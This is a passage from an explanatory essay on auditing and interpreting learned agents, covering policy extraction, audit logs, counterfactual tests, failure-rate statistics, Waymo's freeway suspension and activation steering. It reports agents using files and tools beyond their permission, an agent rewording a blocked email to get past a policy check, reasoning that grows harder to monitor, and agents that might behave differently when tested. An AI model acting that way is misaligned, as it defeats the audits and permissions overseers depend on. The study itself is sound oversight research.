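Developers can also use a behaviour tree to train an agent whose policy is an ordinary network. In the method of Potteiger and colleagues, the tree determines the agent's rewards. For each subtask, it checks whether the agent is near the right object and whether it has finished. The agent gains reward when one of these conditions becomes true and loses some when it becomes false again, for example because the agent dropped the key. The tree also restricts the agent's actions. On its way to a door, the agent can only turn and move forward, and once there it can only turn and operate the door.

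ChatGPT-5 wrote the conditions, and a program called Z3 checked them. Z3 determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, so it can search for counterexamples to a claim. ChatGPT-5's first condition for having opened a door was that the door is open. But when the agent stands in the doorway, it hides the door and the grid world no longer lists the door as open, so the agent would have lost reward for walking through. Z3 found that the condition didn't stay true, and ChatGPT-5 added the missing case. A mistake like this is much harder to find if the reward comes from a learned model.

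In the task with the most subtasks, agents trained with the full method succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for agents trained without the restrictions on actions. In a task with a robot gripper, the restrictions sometimes kept the agent from finding a better solution.

Potteiger and colleagues also compared their tree with a state machine that gives similar rewards. For three subtasks, the tree was larger, with 36 transitions inside its leaves compared with 24 in the state machine. But a designer can add a subtask to the tree by attaching one new branch, whereas a new subtask in the state machine needs transitions back to all the earlier ones.

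In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) also use the tree to find what a trained agent does badly. The leaves of their trees hold statements such as "reach A at some point" or "always stay away from C". Each statement gets a score that is positive if the agent's run satisfies it, and larger if it does so by a wider margin. After a run, an algorithm matches each stretch of the run to a part of the tree and scores each part. A developer may then find that the agent reaches A reliably but comes too close to C.

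The same scores serve as rewards, and the tree sets the order in which the agent practises the subtasks. When the task was to reach a target and avoid hazards, agents satisfied the whole specification in 85% of runs in a grid world, compared with 74% for the best alternative method. In a world with continuous movement, the figures were 64% and 14%. The experiments covered six specifications in two small simulated worlds.

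A readable reward doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner note that if outcomes are partly random, a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can earn more reward than one that always succeeds narrowly. An auditor can read what the developers rewarded, but has to find out separately what the policy learned, because the policy is still a network.

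### Turning a network into a decision tree

If a network already does a task well, a developer can try to copy its policy into a readable form, usually a decision tree. Each inner node tests a yes-or-no condition on the input, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each leaf gives an action. An algorithm fits the decision tree to data, unlike a behaviour tree, which designers write by hand.

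Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. It works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation it reaches and the action it takes there.
2. Give each situation s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the network, V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start, and the minimum is over all actions.
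3. Draw a training set from the recorded situations, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached. Add these examples to the data and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Without the weights, this would be DAgger with the network as the expert. The weights measure how many points a wrong action could lose. Suppose the network's expected score is 100 points in each of two situations. In one, the worst action still leaves 99 points, and in the other it ends the game with no points. The weights are 1 and 100, so the second situation will appear about 100 times as often as the first in the training set.

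Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an example that is essentially a corridor. The best prize is behind a side door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The expert starts in the middle, walks left and turns in at the door. A policy that always goes left copies every move except the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right copies almost none of the expert's moves but earns nearly the maximum. A developer who only counted matching actions would rate the always-left policy much higher.

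The weights also make the trees smaller. To get a perfect score in the Atari game *Pong*, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees still don't balance size and performance as well as possible.

A developer can prove properties of an agent that is written as a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues wrote a simplified *Pong* in which a single paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They wrote the tree and the game's physics as logical formulas and used Z3 to search for a way to lose. Z3 found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

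They found the situations where the tree chose a bad action and added one node at the top that chooses a safer action in those cases. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses from any starting position in the range they specified. Each check took about five seconds or less.

The original network didn't have this flaw, so the copying had introduced it. But Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had other flaws. The proof only covers the tree, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the tree in the game instead of the network.

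This kind of proof also requires equations for the environment. Bastani and colleagues didn't have them for the real *Pong*, so they could only check whether the tree would keep its action if the inputs changed slightly. This check took under three seconds per situation. The same check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations, and in a fifth it hadn't finished after an hour. For a cart that balances a pole, a tree with three nodes got a perfect score. Z3 proved that this tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics.

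### What readability costs

Trees for harder tasks get very large. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 96% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. A person can always trace one decision, which takes about a dozen questions if the tree is balanced, but would have to go through nearly 5,000 leaves to know everything the robot might do. People can't work through a tree that large themselves, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER on these grounds.

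In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured the effort of tracing one decision separately from the effort of reading a whole policy. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and wrote these out as plain programs. They used the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the first kind of effort, and its length as a proxy for the second. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a small network's program could be shorter than a tree's.

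The other objection is that readable policies perform worse. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied trained networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows the average reward per run for some of their tasks.

| Task | Network | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
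| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the simpler tasks, the tree performed as well as the network or nearly as well. It scored higher than the network at landing the spacecraft, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On the running and walking robots, it earned only about half the network's reward. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few for these tasks, in which case better performance would require a larger tree that is even harder to read.

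Ringer and Tokic also tried cutting trees down to a size people can read. In a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward. A tree with 126 leaves earned 62%, and one with 32 leaves, small enough to fit on a page, earned 78%. Rewards varied so much between runs that the smaller tree may not be better. They didn't test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

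Kohler and colleagues also found that the trade-off between readability and performance depends on the task. In *Pong*, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. The best compromise was a tree for *Pong* and a small network for landing the spacecraft. None of their simpler policies solved *Seaquest*, an Atari game that they described with 180 numbers, compared with 20 for *Pong*. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. The goalkeeper has 110 inputs, which suggests that it would be hard to replace with a short tree.

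Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data whose features already mean something to people. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains, which a comparison on fixed data would miss, came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

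For agents, somebody usually has to create the meaningful features first. VIPER's *Pong* tree used seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the pixels on the screen. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, found that the choice of features matters a great deal when decision trees copy programs that drive cars. A tree given only the position, speed and heading of nearby cars, with no information about junctions, was less accurate than trees that could choose from 308 features, and it couldn't drive safely.

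So developers can make a policy readable with little loss of performance when a few meaningful numbers describe the situation, and the evidence for Rudin's view is strongest in those cases. For walking robots and games with many objects, developers using current methods still have to choose between performance and a policy that people can read in full.

### Language models with readable parts

Nobody can describe the input of a language model with a few meaningful numbers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore make only part of the model readable. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and builds on concept bottleneck models, which first translate an input into concepts that people have named and then compute the output from them.

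Training such a model requires text with concept labels. The developers built a system that sorts text into more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They then inserted a concept module just before the model's last step, in which it scores every possible next token. The module splits the internal representation into known concepts and a remainder, so that

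score of a token = sum of the known concepts' contributions + contribution of the remainder.

The equation is exact, so Rudin's objection to explanations that only approximate a model does not apply. A developer can see which concepts raised the score of an unwanted token and turn them down while the model runs, without retraining it.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module, at scales ranging over a factor of about a thousand in computation. The module made the models slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

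These results are good evidence against the idea that readable parts must become a greater burden as models grow. But Steerling-8B is readable in a much weaker sense than Rudin's three rules. The equation shows which concepts contributed to a token but not how the layers below produced those concepts, and the remainder has no labels. It also explains only one token at a time, so it wouldn't show an auditor how an office agent's earlier steps led it to send a confidential email.

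## The case for judging an agent by records and tests

A hospital can hold a surgeon to account without knowing how the surgeon's brain works. It needs the operating notes, the results and a standard to compare them with. Some researchers would treat learned agents the same way, and focus on keeping sound records and running enough tests instead of building models people can understand.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no software is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. An institution can demand the reasons for that decision: what the system had to do, which alternatives the developers rejected, and how they checked the result. It can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. Neither requires explaining how the system calculated a particular answer. If a system stays opaque, Kroll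 blames the people who control it for choosing not to test it, document it or show anyone the results.

A lender's model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans. The correlation may be strong, but clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower can buy a suit to get a better score. A competent reviewer would reject the model for those reasons, without tracing how it scored any one borrower.

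Measured outcomes can also support a finding when the mechanism is in dispute. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Rudin disputes ProPublica's other claim, that COMPAS used race, but that objection doesn't affect this finding, because the error rates are the same however COMPAS produced its scores. But error rates don't identify a cause. Kroll notes that the gap follows mathematically if the two groups have different arrest rates and a score must mean the same risk for everyone.

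Kroll concedes that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover how a system works, and that good data achieves nothing if the responsible authority doesn't act on it. His argument is also weaker for some learned agents than for ordinary software. The goalkeeper's developers can at least produce a reward function and a list of inputs. A developer who believes that a language model will keep customer data private usually believes it mainly because the model did so in tests. The case then depends almost entirely on the records and tests, because the design documents add little.

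### What a record has to contain

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each corresponding to a question an auditor would ask. The table shows how they apply to the company agent that emailed a customer's confidential details.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | A gap that would leave it unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log notes a database query, but not which customers it covered or what came back |
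| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | The log has no field for a person's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the program that sent the email, but not the agent that delegated the task to it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator could have edited the log afterwards |

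Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first draft of an email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, this run looks the same as one in which nothing went wrong, and the auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the check.

An auditor who looks only at an agent's finished work can miss that it used files or tools without permission. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work, and included tools and files that the agents had no permission to use. They logged every tool call, file access and message through channels the agents couldn't see. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, got the highest score for completing tasks, 0.82 out of 1. It scored only 0.21 for keeping to the files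 and records it was allowed to use.

Liu and colleagues also found that violations rose with the number of actions, and that agents usually picked a sensible tool but applied it to the wrong record. A log that listed the tools without their inputs would therefore miss many violations.

Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check against an agent's log, with three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide. They show that the result is undecidable if even one field the rule requires is missing from every relevant log entry. For example, a company may require a person to approve every email to an outsider. If its log has no field for approval, a million otherwise complete entries won't establish that any of those emails complied.

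The proof takes one step because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only when the log contains every field the rule needs. This definition is stricter than necessary for proving a violation. If a rule requires both approval and the removal of account numbers, an email containing an account number breaks the rule whether or not anyone approved it. But to prove compliance, the auditor needs all the fields.

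The restriction to rules that a program can check is more serious. Nian and colleagues leave open how to check a rule such as "don't disclose information that could identify the customer", which is close to the email recipient's complaint. A company can instead use a mechanical rule, such as forbidding the agent to send outside messages after it has read customer data, unless a filter has cleaned the data first. But the filter may miss a detail that identifies someone only in context.

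Well-understood techniques can show whether someone has altered an agent's records. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later change to one entry breaks the chain. A digital signature also lets an outsider check the log without trusting the company's own system. The company has to chain and sign the entries from the start, because a signature added later can't show whether anyone altered the log before then.

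### Whether such records are practical

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies, all using their own group's tools. To assess how well prepared current systems are, they scanned the code of six prominent open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings. In 64% of these, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

This evidence is indirect, because the scan looked for security weaknesses and didn't measure whether anyone could audit the agents. It gave only 134 of the findings its highest confidence rating. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. Most of those came from privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose, so the share of false alarms may be lower for other agents.

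Keeping protected logs need not slow an agent much. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised a false alarm on 6 of 500 harmless calls. Storage and privacy are harder problems than speed, since a log detailed enough for an audit may contain customer data that the company is supposed to protect.

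The third study tests a method an auditor can use when the logs are missing. While several agents write a text together, the method slightly shifts each agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a stress test that removed all the agents' names, it scored 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. That is better than no evidence but far too low to assign blame. The company also has to install the method before anything goes wrong, and the method can't establish whether an agent followed a rule.

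Nian and colleagues haven't yet audited one working system from start to finish on all five dimensions.

### Changing one input at a time

Even a complete record doesn't show what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. To find out, an auditor can run the agent twice with one change between the runs. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents a tool for this called TRACE. TRACE runs a language model in an open-source harness, so the auditor can set the instructions, tools and memory. It also logs everything the harness sends to the model.

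Hagar used it to test whether a note about the user, stored in an agent's memory, affects which sources the agent cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

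The memory was either empty or held one of nine short notes. With ten repetitions of each combination, that made 6 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 3,000 runs. Hagar paired each run that had a note with an empty-memory run that used the same model, question and order of articles.

A single sentence saying that the user likes to read a particular publisher had the largest effect. It raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers, and by 39 for right-leaning ones. For GPT-6 Luna, the share for right-leaning publishers rose from 8% to 58%. A note that the user was a Republican shifted citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the content of the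 notes mattered, not just their presence.

A language model's output varies from run to run, so Hagar also checked whether chance could explain the differences. He swapped the labels "note" and "no note" at random within the pairs, recalculated the average difference, and repeated this 100,000 times. For the publisher notes, random swaps almost never produced differences as large as the real ones.

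The average sometimes hid large differences between models. A note describing a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election raised citations of the false or conspiratorial articles by 6.3 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing them in 24% of its answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them.

This experiment identified a cause of the agents' behaviour without anyone looking inside a network, which supports Kroll's position, but the result is narrow. Hagar warns that commercial products may behave differently from his harness, and real memories are longer and messier than one sentence. Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that only appear in combination. If an agent has ten settings with two options each, an auditor can test each change on its own with ten comparisons, but there are 1,024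 combinations.

### How many tests are enough

An auditor may also want to know how often an agent fails at something it has never been seen to fail at. Suppose it fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. Then the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

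(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is at most about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible action sequences, so it works even when there are too many to list.

To show that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 trials, an auditor needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, an auditor who runs 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of never seeing the fault. With 100,000 trials, the chance is still 37%. If one failure occurs, the auditor needs about 474,000 trials with no second failure to support the same claim. This much testing is feasible for a simulated goalkeeper, but much harder if each trial takes an hour or needs a real robot. It may also be necessary, because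 if people use an agent a million times a day, a fault of 1 in 100,000 occurs about ten times a day.

By the same formula, Aegis may still miss up to about 6% of attacks like the 48 it blocked. This estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble those 48, but real attackers would look for ones that get through.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If an auditor runs 300 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 300,000 trials provide little more evidence than 300 would. The bound is then about 1% rather than 1 in 100,000.

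It also breaks down when conditions change. Suppose one trial in 1,000 involves an unusual situation, such as a closed road. Then 300,000 clean trials include only 300 with a closed road, so the agent's failure rate on such trips could still be as high as 1%. If somebody moves the agent to a place where one trip in ten involves a closed road, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.1%. That is 100 times the bound from the original tests, although the agent hasn't changed.

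If the agent does change, the old trials are evidence about a different agent. Retraining changes an agent, and Hagar's results suggest that a single sentence in its memory can too. No number of trials is enough if the agent can recognise a test and behaves differently in one.

### Waymo's crash statistics and its freeway suspension

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has an unusually large driving record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 185 crashes rather than about 1,025. It puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 95%.

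The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar result. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that must be reported to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the roads where they have mostly driven.

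The institute could calculate these rates only because Waymo publishes its mileage. The institute notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that US companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. This is the missing-field problem on a national scale, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the distance driven.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The department also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The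 department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere.

The crash statistics did not reveal this problem beforehand. A car that enters a construction site without hitting anything adds nothing to the crash count, however much danger it causes. The statistics also average over millions of miles of ordinary driving, so even a serious fault in a rare situation barely affects them. Waymo said at the time that an early 2026 edition of the figures compared its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, so that edition is weak evidence about freeways. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle closed freeways badly.

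Reports of individual incidents were more useful to the department. They identified the situation in which the cars went wrong, so the department could ban them from freeways without examining the software. But incident reports don't explain the fault. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May 2026, but these were not enough.

Technopolis News reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Crash statistics won't help much to show this. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake, and those closures would have to be as varied as real ones.

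### Logging duties in the EU

Waymo publishes its mileage by choice, but the European Union's AI Act will make some record-keeping compulsory. Verma and colleagues explain that the Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the companies that provide them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

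The Act came into force in August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could therefore keep logs in good faith and find out during an audit that it never recorded approvals. An office assistant that sends emails probably isn't a high-risk system, so its owner may have no duty under Article 12.

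Who examines the logs also matters. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to trust a company's internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. External audits are more credible, and for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, the Act provides for checks by a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by an EU member state. But Verma and colleagues warn that an external audit carried out after a system is in use may come too late to prevent harm. By then, a company that keeps its logs for only six months may also have deleted the relevant ones.

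## The case for reading and adjusting a model's internal representations

If an agent discloses a customer's confidential details in an email, even perfect logs won't contain the computation that produced the email, because it happened inside the network. Interpretability researchers conclude that an auditor should look for the cause inside the network. If the auditor finds a pattern of numbers that encodes "this is confidential", a developer may also be able to change the agent's behaviour by changing that pattern.

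Language-model agents often write out some reasoning before they act, and a company can log that too. But this record is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

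### How to read a feature and shift it

The internal representation at each layer of a network is a long list of numbers. A feature is anything about the situation or the agent's behaviour that someone might want to read from such a list, such as the height of a robot's hand. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. A researcher collects many situations in which the feature's value is known, records the representation x in each one, and fits weights w and a constant b so that

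reading = w · x + b

comes as close as possible to the known values. Here w · x means multiplying each number in x by its own weight and adding up the results. The researcher then checks the probe on situations held back from the fitting.

An accurate probe shows that the information is in the representation, but the network might not use it. To find out, the researcher can change the representation while the model runs and watch what the agent does. In activation steering, this means adding a vector u to x, which changes the reading by w · u. The smallest u that moves the reading to a chosen target points along w, because any part of u at right angles to w would make the shift longer without affecting the reading. Its formula is

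u = (target − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of w, the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, with w = (3, 4), a reading of 2 and a target of 7. The reading has to rise by 5, and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, so the shift is u = 5/25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). This raises the reading by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, as required. The shift has length 1, while changing only the first number would take a shift of about 1.67 and changing only the second would take 1.25.

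Researchers want the shift to be small because the same numbers also encode other things the agent needs. The formula guarantees the new reading, but only an experiment can show whether the behaviour changes with it. Steering at run time doesn't change the weights, so a developer can switch it off. Some researchers also steer models during training to affect what they learn.

### Steering robots

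Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output movements. Developers usually build these models by taking one already trained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot movements.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether concepts such as "slow" from the earlier training still affect a robot's movements. Each layer of these models contains a large set of fixed vectors, called value vectors, and adds them together in proportions that depend on the input. A value vector makes some words more likely than others, so a researcher can label it by the words it makes most likely, without using a probe. For one vector, these were words for computer mice and keyboards. To steer a robot, Häon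 and colleagues chose vectors with labels such as "slow" and held their proportions at a fixed value.

In simulation, researchers steered a model called OpenVLA through ten tasks, with ten runs per task at each setting. The robot's hand moved about 28% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. They then used another model, π0-FAST, on a physical arm, after training it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at various heights and 120 of it carrying a toy seal at various speeds. The recordings had no height or speed labels.

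Over ten runs per setting, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. Adding the same words to the instruction had less effect, and random vectors had very little. But the "high" and "fast" vectors also made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented the arm's normal movement as high and fast.

The physical speed test was also weaker than it sounds, because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements. The researchers calculated what the steered model would have commanded at each step. The test shows that steering made the model command slower movements, but not that the arm could still have delivered the seal.

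Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used probes and the formula above. They first fitted probes to four models. On held-back data, these accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in the position of the robot's hand. The probes were less accurate for the movement the model was about to command, especially on data from real robots.

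They then steered one of the models, π0.5. For each task, they fitted a probe to runs of the unsteered robot, using labels such as which part of a mug it had grasped, and chose a target range for the probe's reading. While the robot worked, a program calculated the reading and, whenever it was outside the range, added the smallest shift that would bring it inside. This increased computing time by about 1%. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred, in 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 physical runs for each of the other tasks.

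| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Probe and formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

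The probe-based method did best in all four tasks, which is good evidence that the probes found something that affects behaviour. But this doesn't show that the robot is safe. The formula always puts the reading in the target range, yet the steered robot still took the mug by its rim, with a finger in the coffee, in 13 of 50 runs. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues recommend combining steering with filters on the robot's movements, which can come with guarantees.

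In a further test, the robot had to keep an object below 10 cm, or lift it above 20 cm, while carrying it. Steering worked well, but so did limiting the commanded movements. A height limit is easy to write as a rule about movements, but a probe is more useful for instructions that are much harder to write that way, such as "Hold the mug by the handle".

### Steering towards success

The robots in those experiments could already do their tasks, and the researchers changed how the robots did them. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make a robot succeed more often. They used π0.5 on 15 simulated tasks in which the background or object positions differed from its training. Its success rates on these tasks ranged from about 10% to 85%.

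For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs and fitted linear probes to classify the model's representations as coming from one group or the other. They used each probe's weights as a steering direction and tried several strengths in short trials before the main test of 150 runs per task. Average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, and 12 of the 15 tasks improved. Success at putting milk in a basket rose from 19% to 73%. Steering in a random direction left the average at 44.0%, which suggests that the improvement depended on the direction used.

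On a physical robot, the method raised the number of successful runs out of 50 from 12 to 22 for removing a memory module from a circuit board, and from 6 to 16 for pulling out a USB connector. It also raised the success rate of a different kind of model, Cosmos Policy, from 35.4% to 55.4% on eight simulated tasks, although the researchers had to change where and how they applied it.

The results are less clear as an explanation of the robot's failures. Of the 12 tasks that improved, seven did so when the researchers subtracted the classifiers' weights, which moves the representation away from what the classifier labels as failure. The other five, including the milk task, and both physical tasks improved when the researchers added the weights, which moves the representation towards failure. They chose between adding and subtracting by trial. Lei and colleagues suggest that each direction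 represents some factor the task needs in the right amount, and that the robot sometimes has too little of it and sometimes too much. If so, a developer can use the direction without knowing what it represents, but an auditor who reported it as "the failure feature" would be wrong.

The directions were also quite specific, although one for putting a bowl on a plate against a changed background raised success from 62% to 86% when the objects were rearranged instead. A direction that helped the robot find alphabet soup among rearranged objects reduced its success to 46% when the background changed. The robot had been confusing the soup with butter when the objects were rearranged and with salad dressing when the background changed.

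### Reading a plan

All these probes read one feature at a time, but an auditor may want to know what an agent will do several steps ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read a multi-step plan from a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network had learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game's rules.

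The researchers guessed that a plan might consist of the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They fitted probes to predict both for every square, with "never" as a possible answer. The probes did far better when given the network's representations than when given the board itself, which suggests that the network, not the probes, had computed the answers. Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a map with arrows running from boxes to targets.

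The map also changes as the network computes. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, its map predicted its later actions better. An auditor can therefore see the route the agent settles on and some of the alternatives it drops. This partly solves a problem with maps of single actions, such as the *Overcooked* agent's move to the right, which don't show what the action is for.

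To check that the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. In the network's last layer, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 98.8% of cases. With vectors from probes with random weights, it did so in 27.8% of cases. When they tried to reroute a box instead of the agent, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

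The evidence that this agent acts on the plan is strong, because the comparison with random vectors suggests that the change of route was not just the effect of disturbing the network. But the researchers first had to guess the plan's two ingredients, and their work was easier because each square of the board has its own place in the network's representation. An office agent's plan to query a database and send an email has no such layout. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of *Pac-Man*, but leave open whether networks learn to plan in general.

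### Incomplete features and misleading labels

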